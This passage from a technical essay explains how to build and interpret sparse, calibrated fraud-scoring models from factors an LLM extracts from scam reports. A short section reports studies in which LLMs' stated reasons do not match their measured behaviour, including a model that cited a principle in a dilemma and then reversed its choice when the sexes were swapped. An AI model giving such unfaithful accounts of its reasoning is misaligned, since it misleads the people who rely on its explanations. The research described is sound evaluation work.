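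**Masking** replaces passages that reveal the outcome. Ovcharov replaced the label names in six tasks with a neutral marker and asked nine LLMs the same questions again. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 model-task pairs. Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch decisions, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within about a point of its original score on five of the six tasks.

Masking works only if we know what gives the answer away. In the Dutch decisions, the name of the office that issued a document still revealed its form after masking, so a high score on masked text doesn't prove that the leak is gone. Masking can also remove useful information. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) masked every number in its case descriptions to hide the statute numbers it was trying to predict. Losing the dates and sums of money mattered little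 for that task but would matter for scam reports. When old records have timestamps, it is safer to give the extractor only the text that existed before the decision.

**Irrelevant control factors** can be used to test for leakage without reference codes. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concepts in an image classifier with random strings of letters, then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85% on a set of 100 categories. The classifier could bypass the concepts because it used two linear steps in a row, which are equivalent to a single linear step. An LLM that answers yes/no questions doesn't have this flaw, but it can be tested the same way.

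The agency could ask the language model whether each report mentions the weather, or how well organised it is, and see whether the answers predict fraud. The answers to Lee and colleagues' ten unrelated questions predicted depression poorly, which is reassuring about their extractor. The test assumes that the control question is unrelated to fraud. If scam victims write disorganised reports because they are upset, an accurate answer about organisation will predict fraud too. Control questions should also require the same kind of judgment as the real factors, because a question about the weather may be so easy that the model's overall impression of the report doesn't affect the answer.

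### Correcting the coefficients with reference codes

If the agency knows how often the extractor is wrong, it can work backwards to the true counts. Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, do this for linear regression, using the error rates and how common each true value is. For a single yes/no factor and a group of $n$ reports, the calculation is

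$$\text{true yes} = \frac{\text{marked yes} - f \times n}{s - f}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the share of reports without the factor that the extractor wrongly marks "yes". With random errors, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. Among the 300 frauds, this gives (230 − 30) / 0.8 = 250, and among the other 700 reports, (270 − 70) / 0.8 = 250. The odds ratio returns to 9.

This simple version assumes that the error rates are the same whatever the outcome, which is false when there is leakage. The leaking extractor has a sensitivity of 100% and wrongly marks 20 of 500 reports, so $f = 0.04$. Correcting with those overall rates changes 16.2 to 17.4, which is further from the truth. The agency needs separate rates for fraud and non-fraud. Among the frauds without the factor, the extractor wrongly marks 20 of 50, so $f = 0.4$, and the corrected number of frauds with the factor is (270 − 120)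 / 0.6 = 250.

A random check of 100 reports would contain only about five of those 50 frauds and two of the 20 errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* therefore recommends sampling separately from each combination of extracted value and outcome. As before, the coders should not know the outcome.

The human codes can also correct the counts directly. Suppose coders read a random fifth of the 270 frauds marked "yes", which is 54 reports, and find four with no request for secrecy. Each of the four stands for five reports, so the estimated count falls by 20, to 250. If they find no errors in their samples from the other combinations, the odds ratio is again 9. Chance matters with samples this small, since finding two errors instead of four would give an odds ratio of 11.7, and finding six would give 7.2.

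*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) uses this kind of correction. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced it for regressions in which the predicted quantity is the outcome. Each text gets a corrected value:

$$\tilde y = \hat y + \frac{R}{\pi}(y - \hat y)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted value, $y$ is the human code, $R$ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability of selecting the text for coding. For the secrecy factor, a wrong "yes" that a coder catches becomes 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. This value makes no sense for a single report, but the correction makes the total right on average.

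Replacing the extractor's answers with human codes wherever those exist is not enough. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes this as a separate approach that can leave bias. In the example, the replacement would fix four errors and leave 16, giving an odds ratio of about 14.1.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) can correct the coefficient itself. In its simplest form, the agency fits the model to the extractor's values for all reports, then fits it twice more on the human-coded subsample, once with each set of values. The difference between the two subsample coefficients is the correction:

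$$b_{\text{corrected}} = b_{\text{extractor, all}} + (b_{\text{human, sample}} - b_{\text{extractor, sample}})$$

Most early tests of PPI used predicted outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends PPI to predicted covariates, which here are the extracted factors, and to samples that include some kinds of text more often than others.

Both methods work even when the extractor is poor, but the estimates are then more uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports a test of DSL on 17 annotation tasks with only 25 human codes each. The confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on every task. The test estimated how common each label was, which is easier than estimating the coefficients of a model with 20 factors. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping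 the LLM's probabilities, rather than only its most likely answer, can affect the precision of corrected regressions. Using probabilities is less risky in a corrected regression than in an uncorrected model, because the human codes are used to correct the LLM's errors.

DSL and PPI assume that the human-coded texts are a random sample with known selection probabilities, so a batch of easy reports chosen for convenience doesn't qualify. The standard versions also assume that the human codes are correct, an assumption that *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses. If coders share the extractor's halo effect, the correction will preserve it. For a factor such as "the writer sounds frightened", it isn't clear that a single true value exists.

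A corrected coefficient describes how the true factor relates to fraud, but it isn't always the best one for scoring new reports. With random errors, 46% of the reports marked "yes" and 14% of those marked "no" are fraud. The uncorrected model gives those probabilities. The corrected model would give 50% and 10%, which are right given the factor's true value but not given the extractor's answer. The agency should score unchecked reports with the uncorrected model and use the corrected coefficients when it makes claims about what distinguishes fraud.

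## Fitting a sparse linear model

Once the consumer agency has a table of factor values and known outcomes, it can fit the weights. Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights that make the known outcomes most probable. With many factors and few frauds, some weights will reflect chance, and almost none will be exactly zero. Penalizing large weights reduces the effect of chance, and some penalties also remove factors by setting their weights to zero.

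### Why the lasso removes factors

The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|b_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if report $i$ was a fraud and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the model's probability of fraud. The part before the plus sign is the *log loss*, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the outcomes. For a real fraud, a probability of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.60, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The part after the plus sign is the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The L2 penalty, also known as *ridge*, uses $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum b_j^2$ instead.

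Near zero, the L1 penalty grows much faster than the L2 penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and a coefficient moves from 0 to 0.01, the L1 penalty rises by 0.002 and the L2 penalty by only 0.00001. The improvement in fit from such a small step is roughly proportional to the step. The lasso therefore leaves a coefficient at zero unless the fit improves by more than $\lambda$ per unit change in the coefficient, while under L2 almost any improvement is enough to make the coefficient nonzero.

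The arithmetic is simplest in least-squares regression with *orthonormal* factors, meaning that they are uncorrelated and the squared values of each add up to 1. Each coefficient then has its own separate solution. If $c$ is the unpenalised coefficient, the lasso minimises $\frac{1}{2}(b-c)^2+\lambda|b|$, which gives

$$b=\text{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,\;0)$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.2, three unpenalised coefficients change as follows:

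| Unpenalised | Lasso | L2 | Elastic net | Best two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty rate of 0.2, the lasso subtracts 0.2 from each coefficient and stops at zero. L2 divides each coefficient by 1.2, so none reaches zero. The elastic net applies both penalties, here each at a rate of 0.2. It is useful when factors overlap, because the lasso tends to keep one of two near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily, while the elastic net tends to share the weight between them.

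The lasso also cuts the middle factor's weight by two-thirds, even though that factor may be genuine. Limiting the number of factors avoids this shrinkage because the remaining factors keep their full coefficients. But when factors are correlated, a program has to compare combinations of them, and there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five factors from 50.

### Scores that people can add up by hand

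Doctors use a score called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. The risk is 1.9% for a patient with no points and 18.2% for one with all six. A panel of experts chose those factors and points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents a way to learn such scores from data.

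The obvious shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round the coefficients. In the agency's hypothetical classifier, this turns the coefficients of 2.0 (gift card), 1.2 (money sent) and −0.8 (company's confirmation) into 2, 1 and −1, which understates the sent money and overstates the confirmation. Multiplying by 2.5 first gives exactly 5, 3 and −2, so each point is worth 0.4 in log-odds:

| Points | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
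|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud | 2% | 5% | 7% | 14% | 27% | 35% | 55% |

Real coefficients rarely round neatly to integers. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of lasso coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding removes half of the factors, and the remaining coefficients still reflect the lasso's shrinkage.

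FasterRisk instead looks for the best model with a limited number of factors and coefficients between −5 and 5. It then swaps factors one at a time to collect other models that fit nearly as well. For each model, it tries multiplying the coefficients by about 20 different values, each time rounding the results one by one in whichever direction worsens the fit least. This takes minutes and gives the user several score cards to choose from. Two cards for judging whether a breast lesion was malignant had almost the same AUROC on test data, 0.853 and 0.859, although one used an oval shape as a factor and the other used an age of 45 or older.

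Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, minimises the log loss plus a fixed penalty for each factor, and allows only small whole numbers as weights. It can also prove that no better model exists under the same restrictions. If a proven optimum still predicts poorly, the agency knows that its restrictions are too tight and that a longer search won't help. But the proof can take a long time. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a credit dataset, RiskSLIM reached the 15-minute time limit on every model with more than one factor.

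Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, go further and make every factor worth one point, because bedside staff have to remember the score and add it up under pressure. They report an AUROC comparable to that of more flexible interpretable models across eight clinical tasks. An anti-scam agency already needs a computer to run the extractor, so it has less reason to accept equal weights. For the agency, the main benefit of whole-number weights is that a caseworker can check a score or explain it over the phone.

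Vera Zúñiga points out that MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for calculating clinical scores from notes, counts unmentioned findings as absent or normal. Doing this on a score card can greatly change the result. If a scam report says that money was sent but not how, the score could be 3 or 8, and calling the writer to ask could raise the probability of fraud from 14% to 55%.

### Splitting the data and scaling the factors

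The agency should set aside its test reports before anyone searches for factors. This step is easy to miss. In the main comparison in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, which used tabular data, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) applied the statistical methods for selecting features to the full dataset, including rows later used for evaluation. They therefore added a stricter comparison in which they applied those methods only to the training rows.

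The factors need comparable scales because the lasso penalty depends on the size of the coefficients. A factor scored from 0 to 10 needs a smaller coefficient than a yes/no factor to have the same overall effect, so the lasso penalizes it less. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) treat a change from "no" to "yes" as equivalent to a two-standard-deviation change in a graded factor, but they advise using knowledge of the data to choose the scaling where possible.

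Rare yes/no factors need particular care because their scaling affects how much the penalty shrinks their coefficients. Consider two factors that each have a true coefficient of 1 in a linear regression without noise, one present in half the reports and the other in 5%. Suppose the penalty is set under each scaling to shrink the common factor's coefficient to 0.8. According to Larsson and Wallin's formulas, the rare factor's coefficient then shrinks to 0 if the agency leaves both factors as 0 and 1, to 0.54 if it divides each factor by its standard deviation, and to 0.8 if it divides each by its variance.

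With unscaled data, a lasso could easily drop "the caller threatened arrest" because few reports mention it, even if nearly all of those reports are frauds. Dividing each factor by its variance treats a rare factor and a common one equally but makes the rare factor's coefficient noisier, so Larsson and Wallin suggest trying several scalings and comparing the resulting predictions.

### Choosing the penalty

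In ten-fold *cross-validation*, the agency divides the training reports into ten parts, fits the model on nine and measures the log loss on the tenth. It repeats this until each part has been left out once, then does the same for other values of $\lambda$. If a search chose the factors using the labels, the search should run again inside each fold, or the estimated loss will be too low. Here are some invented results:

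| Penalty ($\lambda$) | Factors kept | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19 | 0.172 |
| 0.004 | 12 | 0.166 |
| 0.010 | 7 | 0.169 |
| 0.030 | 3 | 0.181 |

The 12-factor model has the lowest loss. If the standard error of its loss, calculated from the spread across the ten parts, is 0.005, any model with a loss up to 0.171 is within one standard error of that minimum. The *one-standard-error rule* picks the simplest model in that range, which has seven factors. Cross-validation alone tends to keep too many factors because it optimizes prediction accuracy rather than the selection of only informative factors, as *Probing for Sparse and Fast Variable Selection with Model-Based Boosting* explains.

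$\lambda$ is itself estimated from the data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, found that this estimate can be very uncertain in small datasets, where people most hope a penalty will help.

### Which factors survive a second sample

The factors that a lasso selects might change if it were fitted to a slightly different set of reports. To check how much they change, the agency can draw 1,000 *bootstrap* samples with replacement from the training set, each the same size as the original, and refit the model on each. A factor's *selection frequency* is the share of refits that keep it.

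*Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models for breast cancer risk* (2026) counts a factor as stable if its selection frequency exceeds 70%, and uses the same penalty $\lambda$ in every refit. *Socio-ecological factors of health literacy and physical activity* (2026) chooses $\lambda$ again for each refit, which also captures the uncertainty in $\lambda$. It also requires a factor's coefficient to have the same sign in at least 90% of the refits that keep the factor, which would catch a factor that counts towards fraud in some samples and against it in others.

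Overlapping factors can fail such tests even when they matter. Suppose every refit keeps either "the caller set a deadline" or "the caller rushed the writer", but never both. If each is kept about half the time, a 70% cutoff would remove both. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* describes this problem and procedures that account for which factors replace each other. A simpler remedy for the agency is to merge the two questions and refit the model.

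Once the list of factors is settled, the agency can refit the model on those factors without a penalty to undo the shrinkage. However, this can exaggerate the effects of factors that were selected partly by chance, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for the selection.

### Calibration and the threshold

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, 27 of every 100 reports it scores at 27% turn out to be frauds. Collins and Riley (2020) point out in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* that unpenalised models tend to give probabilities that are too extreme for new cases. Too strong a penalty pulls every probability too far towards the average.

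The agency can correct for both by fitting a logistic regression with the score $z$ as its only input, using cross-validated predictions to avoid using the test reports. If the slope is 0.8, for example, the original scores were too spread out, and the agency can correct them by multiplying by 0.8 and adjusting the intercept. With a point score, the agency can compare the predicted and observed shares of fraud at each number of points. Ustun and Rudin recommend checking AUROC as well, because a model that gives every report the average probability is calibrated but can't tell reports apart.

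The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Investigating is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing a fraud exceeds the expected cost of a needless investigation, which happens when

$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a needless investigation}}{\text{cost of a needless investigation}+\text{cost of a missed fraud}}$$

If a needless investigation costs £200 and a missed fraud costs £1,800, the threshold is 0.1. The agency would then investigate every report with at least 3 points, including those whose only factor is that money has been sent. A threshold of 0.5 would make sense only if the two errors cost the same. If the costs change, the agency can move the threshold without refitting the model.

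### How many labelled reports this takes

When frauds are rare, the number of frauds matters more than the total number of reports. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten positive cases per coefficient. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* points out that people often count only the factors in the final model, though the rule applies to every factor considered. If a search tries 30 factors and keeps eight, the data should include at least 300 frauds, not 80.

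The same paper criticises the rule for ignoring how common the outcome is and how well the factors predict it. Richard Riley and other statisticians have proposed a set of calculations that take both into account. One of them limits overfitting:

$$n=\frac{k}{(S-1)\ln(1-R^2/S)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of candidate coefficients and $R^2$ is the expected Cox–Snell $R^2$, which measures how much the model explains. $S$ is usually 0.9, which means the coefficients should need to shrink by no more than about 10% for new cases. For the agency, I assume that 5% of reports are frauds and that the factors achieve a fifth of the highest possible $R^2$, which makes $R^2$ about 0.066.

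| Model | Candidate coefficients | Share positive | Cases needed | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical model with few predictors | 7 | 7% | 752 | 53 |
| Example from a review of sample sizes | 19 | 18.5% | 488 | 91 |
| Scam reports | 20 | 5% | 2,645 | 132 |
| Pregnancy complications | 118 | 7.6% | 12,196 | 927 |

The clinical figures come from *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* and *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*. The 19-coefficient model needs relatively few cases because its expected $R^2$ is high (0.356). Extraction errors increase the number of reports the agency needs, roughly doubling it if they halve the agency's $R^2$.

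These are minimums. In the seven-predictor example, a lasso fitted to 752 people had an AUROC of about 0.79, but refitting it on bootstrap samples changed the predicted risks by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which is sizeable when the average risk is 7%.

An agency with plenty of old reports can extract factors from only the frauds and a random tenth of the rest. This makes the odds of fraud in the training data ten times too high, so the agency has to subtract $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, from the fitted intercept.

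### Should an LLM choose which factors to keep?

An LLM can also judge, without seeing the labels, which factors are likely to matter. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) gave GPT-4 the names of the columns in a table and a description of the prediction task. Models using the columns it rated highest were often competitive with models using columns the lasso chose.

Memar and colleagues got a less favourable result. They gave their LLMs the column names and summary statistics, but no information about how each column related to the outcome. Limited to about a third of the columns, the best statistical selector averaged an AUROC of 0.890 across three classification datasets, the lasso averaged 0.877, and an LLM trained for the task by reinforcement learning averaged 0.799.

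That LLM was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by 2026 standards, and it had scored slightly better before the extra training (0.819). The much larger Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.878 but kept 61% of the columns. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, made all of the final predictions, so the ranking might differ for a linear model.

The column names carried information, but the LLM relied on them too readily. When Memar and colleagues attached the names to the wrong columns of a house-price dataset, the share of variation the model explained fell from 0.886 to 0.542.

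It is safer to combine the LLM's judgment with the data than to rely on it alone. *LLM-Lasso* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2025) gives each factor its own penalty, which is lower if the LLM rates the factor as important. Cross-validation sets the weight of these ratings, which can be zero. The method's cross-validation loss is therefore never higher than the plain lasso's. The paper presents this as a guarantee that the method never does worse than the plain lasso, but the guarantee does not extend to new data.

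Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) tested that guarantee in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, using simulations where only 20 of 1,000 factors mattered. With mediocre ratings, LLM-Lasso's errors in the coefficients were up to 1.64 times those of the plain lasso. In one such setting, LLM-Lasso kept 36% of the useless factors with the top rating and none of the useful factors with the bottom rating.

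Their alternative uses the ratings as a Bayesian prior on which coefficients are nonzero. If $w_j$ is the LLM's rating of factor $j$ from 1 to 5, the prior probability that the factor belongs in the model is

$$\theta_j=s\,\frac{w_j^{\eta}}{\text{average of } w^{\eta}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of factors expected to matter, and $\eta$ controls how much the ratings count. When $\eta=0$, which has a prior probability of one half, every factor has the same chance of mattering. In the simulations, good ratings helped a lot and random ratings did almost no harm.

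The researchers also predicted kidney injury in five groups of 163 to 265 heart surgery patients, with more than 1,000 candidate factors. GPT-5.2's ratings reduced the squared error of a standard Bayesian model by 5% on average. Asking GPT-5.2 for the probabilities directly made the Bayesian model worse in all five groups.

These studies used tabular data, not factors that an LLM had extracted from text. The LLM's choice of factors for the agency already reflects its judgment of what is relevant, so having it rate them may add little. If it was given the labels when it proposed the factors, using its ratings as a prior would count the same evidence twice. I would use the LLM to propose factors, select among them by fitting a lasso to the data, and consider a prior based on the LLM's ratings only when there are too few frauds for the lasso to be stable.

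### What a sum of weights cannot express

Fixed weights leave no room for exceptions. Suppose that a gift card request means nothing once the company has confirmed that the contact is genuine. (Some companies really do ask their staff to buy gift cards as rewards for customers.)

| Factors present | True share of fraud | Sum of weights | With an interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
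| Gift card | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Confirmation | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 2% | 14% | 2% |

The gift card request should add 2.0 to the log-odds when there is no confirmation and nothing when there is one, so no single weight is right in both cases. Fitting the model to all four kinds of report would produce a compromise that is somewhat wrong for each kind.

An *interaction term* is an extra column that is 1 only when both factors are present. With a coefficient of −2.0, it cancels the gift card's weight in those reports. But the gift card's coefficient now describes only reports without a confirmation, so readers need to look at the interaction too to interpret it correctly.

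Adding every possible pair greatly increases the number of reports needed. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, which makes 210 candidate coefficients. If the pairs added nothing to $R^2$, the agency would need about 28,000 reports instead of 2,645. Pairs are also rare. If 20% of reports mention a gift card and 10% a confirmation, and the two are unrelated, only 2% mention both.

Larsson and Wallin found that the common practice of standardising an interaction column shrinks its coefficient too much unless the yes/no factor is present in about half the cases, so the lasso may drop a real exception. They recommend subtracting each factor's average before multiplying the two, then dividing the product by both factors' scales.

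Adding only the exceptions that an expert can explain in advance is usually better. The agency could replace the gift card column with "gift card requested and no confirmation from the company", which code can work out from two answers. The extractor still answers one simple question at a time, and the score card needs no extra line. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues similarly let an LLM propose rules that join conditions with "and" or "or". They test the rules on data and keep them short enough to remember.

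In a linear model, each step on a graded scale has the same effect, so going from 1 to 2 for "how frightened the writer sounds" counts as much as going from 8 to 9. An *additive model* replaces the single weight with a curve. One way to build the curve is to split the scale into yes/no steps. For example, a FasterRisk score card for breast lesions gives one point for being 45 or older and three more for being 60 or older.

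Such a model is still a sum, but the reader has to follow a curve or a set of steps for each factor instead of a single number. It also doesn't help with the gift card exception, because a yes/no factor has only two values, so its curve is equivalent to a single weight. An additive model can include curves for pairs of factors, with much the same drawbacks as other interactions. Some systems learn sets of rules with exceptions.

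## Reading the coefficients and their limits

A fitted linear model gives the agency a complete list of the factors used to calculate a score. If the writer's age is not on the list, it can affect the score only by influencing the extractor's answers about the listed factors. The agency can also calculate exactly how much each factor adds to or subtracts from a score. In the hypothetical classifier, a report with all three factors starts at −3.0, gains 2.0 for the gift card and 1.2 for the sent money, and loses 0.8 for the company's confirmation, for a total of −0.6. A caseworker can also flip a factor's value and redo the sum to see whether the result would change.

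These contributions are exact, but they depend on the starting point, which here is a report with no factors present. The agency could start from the average report instead. Suppose 5% of reports mention a gift card, 50% mention sent money and 10% mention a confirmation. The average score is then −2.38, and the contributions become +1.9, +0.6 and −0.72. The score is still −0.6, but the sent money now counts for half as much, because half of all reports mention it. A report that doesn't mention sent money now gets −0.6 for that factor instead of 0. Anyone explaining a score should therefore say which starting point they used.

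### Asking the LLM for its reasons instead

An LLM that judges a report directly will also give reasons when asked. These may be easier to read than a table of weights, but they are just more generated text and aren't guaranteed to describe how the LLM reached its answer.

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, checked this on records from LendingClub, an American lending platform. They gave three small open LLMs 21 facts about a loan and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. Separately, they asked whether each feature would help, hurt or make no difference. They compared those answers with SHAP values, which estimate a feature's contribution by varying the inputs and averaging the changes in the prediction. (For a linear model's score, SHAP gives the contributions measured from the average, as above.)

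The stated and measured effects often matched. In the explanations from all three LLMs, a high debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, and the SHAP values matched this for two of them. For the third, Gemma-2-9B, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment.

The follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), counted the matches for four LLMs on three financial tasks. Gemma-2-9B did best, with 57.2% of its stated directions matching the measured ones. The other three matched on 29% to 47% when the prompt also asked for a rationale. Random guessing among the three options would match on 33%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the LLMs stated a direction for each feature in general, not for a particular decision. The LLMs were also small, and two of them ranked cases worse than chance on one task, so the measured directions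 may be partly noise.

Newer models give a better impression. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each one answered a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease and explained its answer. Other LLMs then had to predict what it would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

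$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour. They also helped more than explanations written by other LLMs that had given the same answer. A linear model would score 1 on this measure, because anyone with the weights and the new factor values can calculate the new answer.

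Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor, and the rate for frontier models was around 7%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of whether such explanations are faithful don't suit LLMs, partly because asking for an explanation can change the prediction.

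### Units and spread

The factor with the largest coefficient isn't necessarily the most important. Suppose the agency's classifier also includes a score from 0 to 10 for how frightened the writer sounds, with a coefficient of 0.15. If the agency rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, the coefficient becomes 1.5 and every prediction stays the same.

| Factor | Coefficient | Largest possible effect | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation |
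|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card (in 5% of reports) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Money sent (in 50%) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sounds frightened (0–10) | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.38 |

A gift card request adds the most to the score of a report that mentions one. Mentions of sent money do more to separate reports, because half of the reports contain them. The last column contains *standardised* coefficients, which put the factors on a common scale but depend on the sample. If gift card requests rose from 5% of reports to 20%, their standardised coefficient would rise from 0.44 to 0.80, although each request would still add 2.0 to the score.

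### Factors that overlap

Take two standardised factors that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, such as "the caller set a deadline" and "the caller rushed the writer", both scored on a scale. The first has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and the second 0.5. The outcome here is a number, such as the amount lost, also standardised. Linear regression gives them these weights:

$$b_1=\frac{0.6-0.9\times0.5}{1-0.9^2}=0.79,\qquad b_2=\frac{0.5-0.9\times0.6}{1-0.9^2}=-0.21$$

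The second factor correctly gets a negative weight, even though higher values of it go with larger losses. If it were related to the outcome only through its overlap with the first factor, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The real correlation is slightly lower, so among reports with the same deadline score, those with more rushing have slightly smaller losses.

That conclusion is fragile. If the second correlation were 0.55 instead of 0.5, the weights would be 0.55 and +0.05. Even with the correlation at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the second weight would run from about −0.47 to 0.04 with 200 reports. It would take about five times as many reports to estimate that weight as precisely as if the factors were uncorrelated.

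A structure coefficient, which Lee and colleagues used to rank their depression factors, is a factor's correlation with the model's prediction. It equals the factor's correlation with the outcome divided by the model's multiple correlation, $R$ (Nimon, Zientek and Thompson, 2015, *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*). Here $R^2$ = 0.79 × 0.6 − 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.37, so $R$ is 0.61.

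| | Correlation with outcome | Weight | Structure coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rushing | 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.82 |

The weight of −0.21 is how much the prediction changes when the rushing score rises by one standard deviation and the deadline score stays the same. The structure coefficient of 0.82 means that reports with more rushing usually get higher predictions. Neither shows that rushing is useful to the model, and dropping it would lower the share of variation explained only from 36.8% to 36.0%.

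The LendingClub data may contain a real case of this. AlMarri and colleagues also trained LightGBM, a model made of decision trees, and found that a higher interest rate pushed its predictions toward repayment. This looks backwards, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. But the model's inputs also included each loan's risk grade, so the reversed sign may describe only what the interest rate adds once the grade is known, though the study doesn't test this.

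### Factors that only correct other factors

A factor can get a large weight even when it has no relation to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. A good model will subtract the part of blood pressure that is due to age, so age gets a weight although old and young people are equally likely to have the disease. Statisticians call such a factor a *suppressor*.

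*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example of the problem. The first factor is $x_1=s+d$, where $s$ is the signal we want and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance, and the second is $x_2=d$. Then $x_1-x_2$ equals the signal. The weights are 1 and −1, so both factors look equally important, although the second contains no signal.

In the agency's case, $x_1$ could be how frightened the writer sounds, which depends partly on what the caller did and partly on how emotionally the writer always writes. If $x_2$ measures the writer's usual style, it will get a negative weight, because without it emotional writers would get scores that are too high. A reader might mistake this correction for a sign that the agency distrusts emotional people.

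*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) uses such cases to dispute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. Sparsity doesn't solve the problem, because a sparse model may need the suppressor to predict well. Structure coefficients help. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that a closely related measure, the covariance between a factor and the model's output, is zero for the suppressor in its example. Nimon and colleagues recommend reading the weight and the structure coefficient together. A large weight with a structure coefficient near zero suggests a suppressor, while a small weight with a large structure coefficient suggests that the factor overlaps with others.

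### Confidence intervals after the data have chosen the factors

A search that tries many useless factors will usually keep some by chance. If the agency keeps a factor because its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but the true coefficient is zero, the interval must miss the true coefficient.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a similar situation, in which an analyst picks the candidate with the largest estimate and calculates an ordinary 90% interval for it. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval contained the true value in less than 1% of the simulated datasets. This rose to 78% with a medium effect and 89% with a strong one. Selection makes the interval least reliable when the evidence is weak, because chance then decides which candidate is picked.

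The severity of this problem varies with regression models. In the simulations in *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (2016), ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value as little as 68% of the time. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) found a milder problem in other scenarios, including one where a 95% interval always had at least about 91% coverage.

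Part of the difficulty is that a coefficient's true value depends on which other factors are in the selected model, as *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) points out. The deadline factor has a weight of 0.79 when rushing is in the model and 0.60 when it isn't, and both are correct. The paper calculates valid confidence intervals for the coefficients in whichever model the lasso picked, based on how the estimates would vary among datasets that lead to the same choice.

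The simplest remedy is to split the data. The agency chooses the factors using one half of its training reports, then fits the weights and calculates ordinary intervals on the other half. This works however the agency chose the factors, including by an LLM search, as long as nobody used the second half to choose them. But each step then has only half the frauds to work with.

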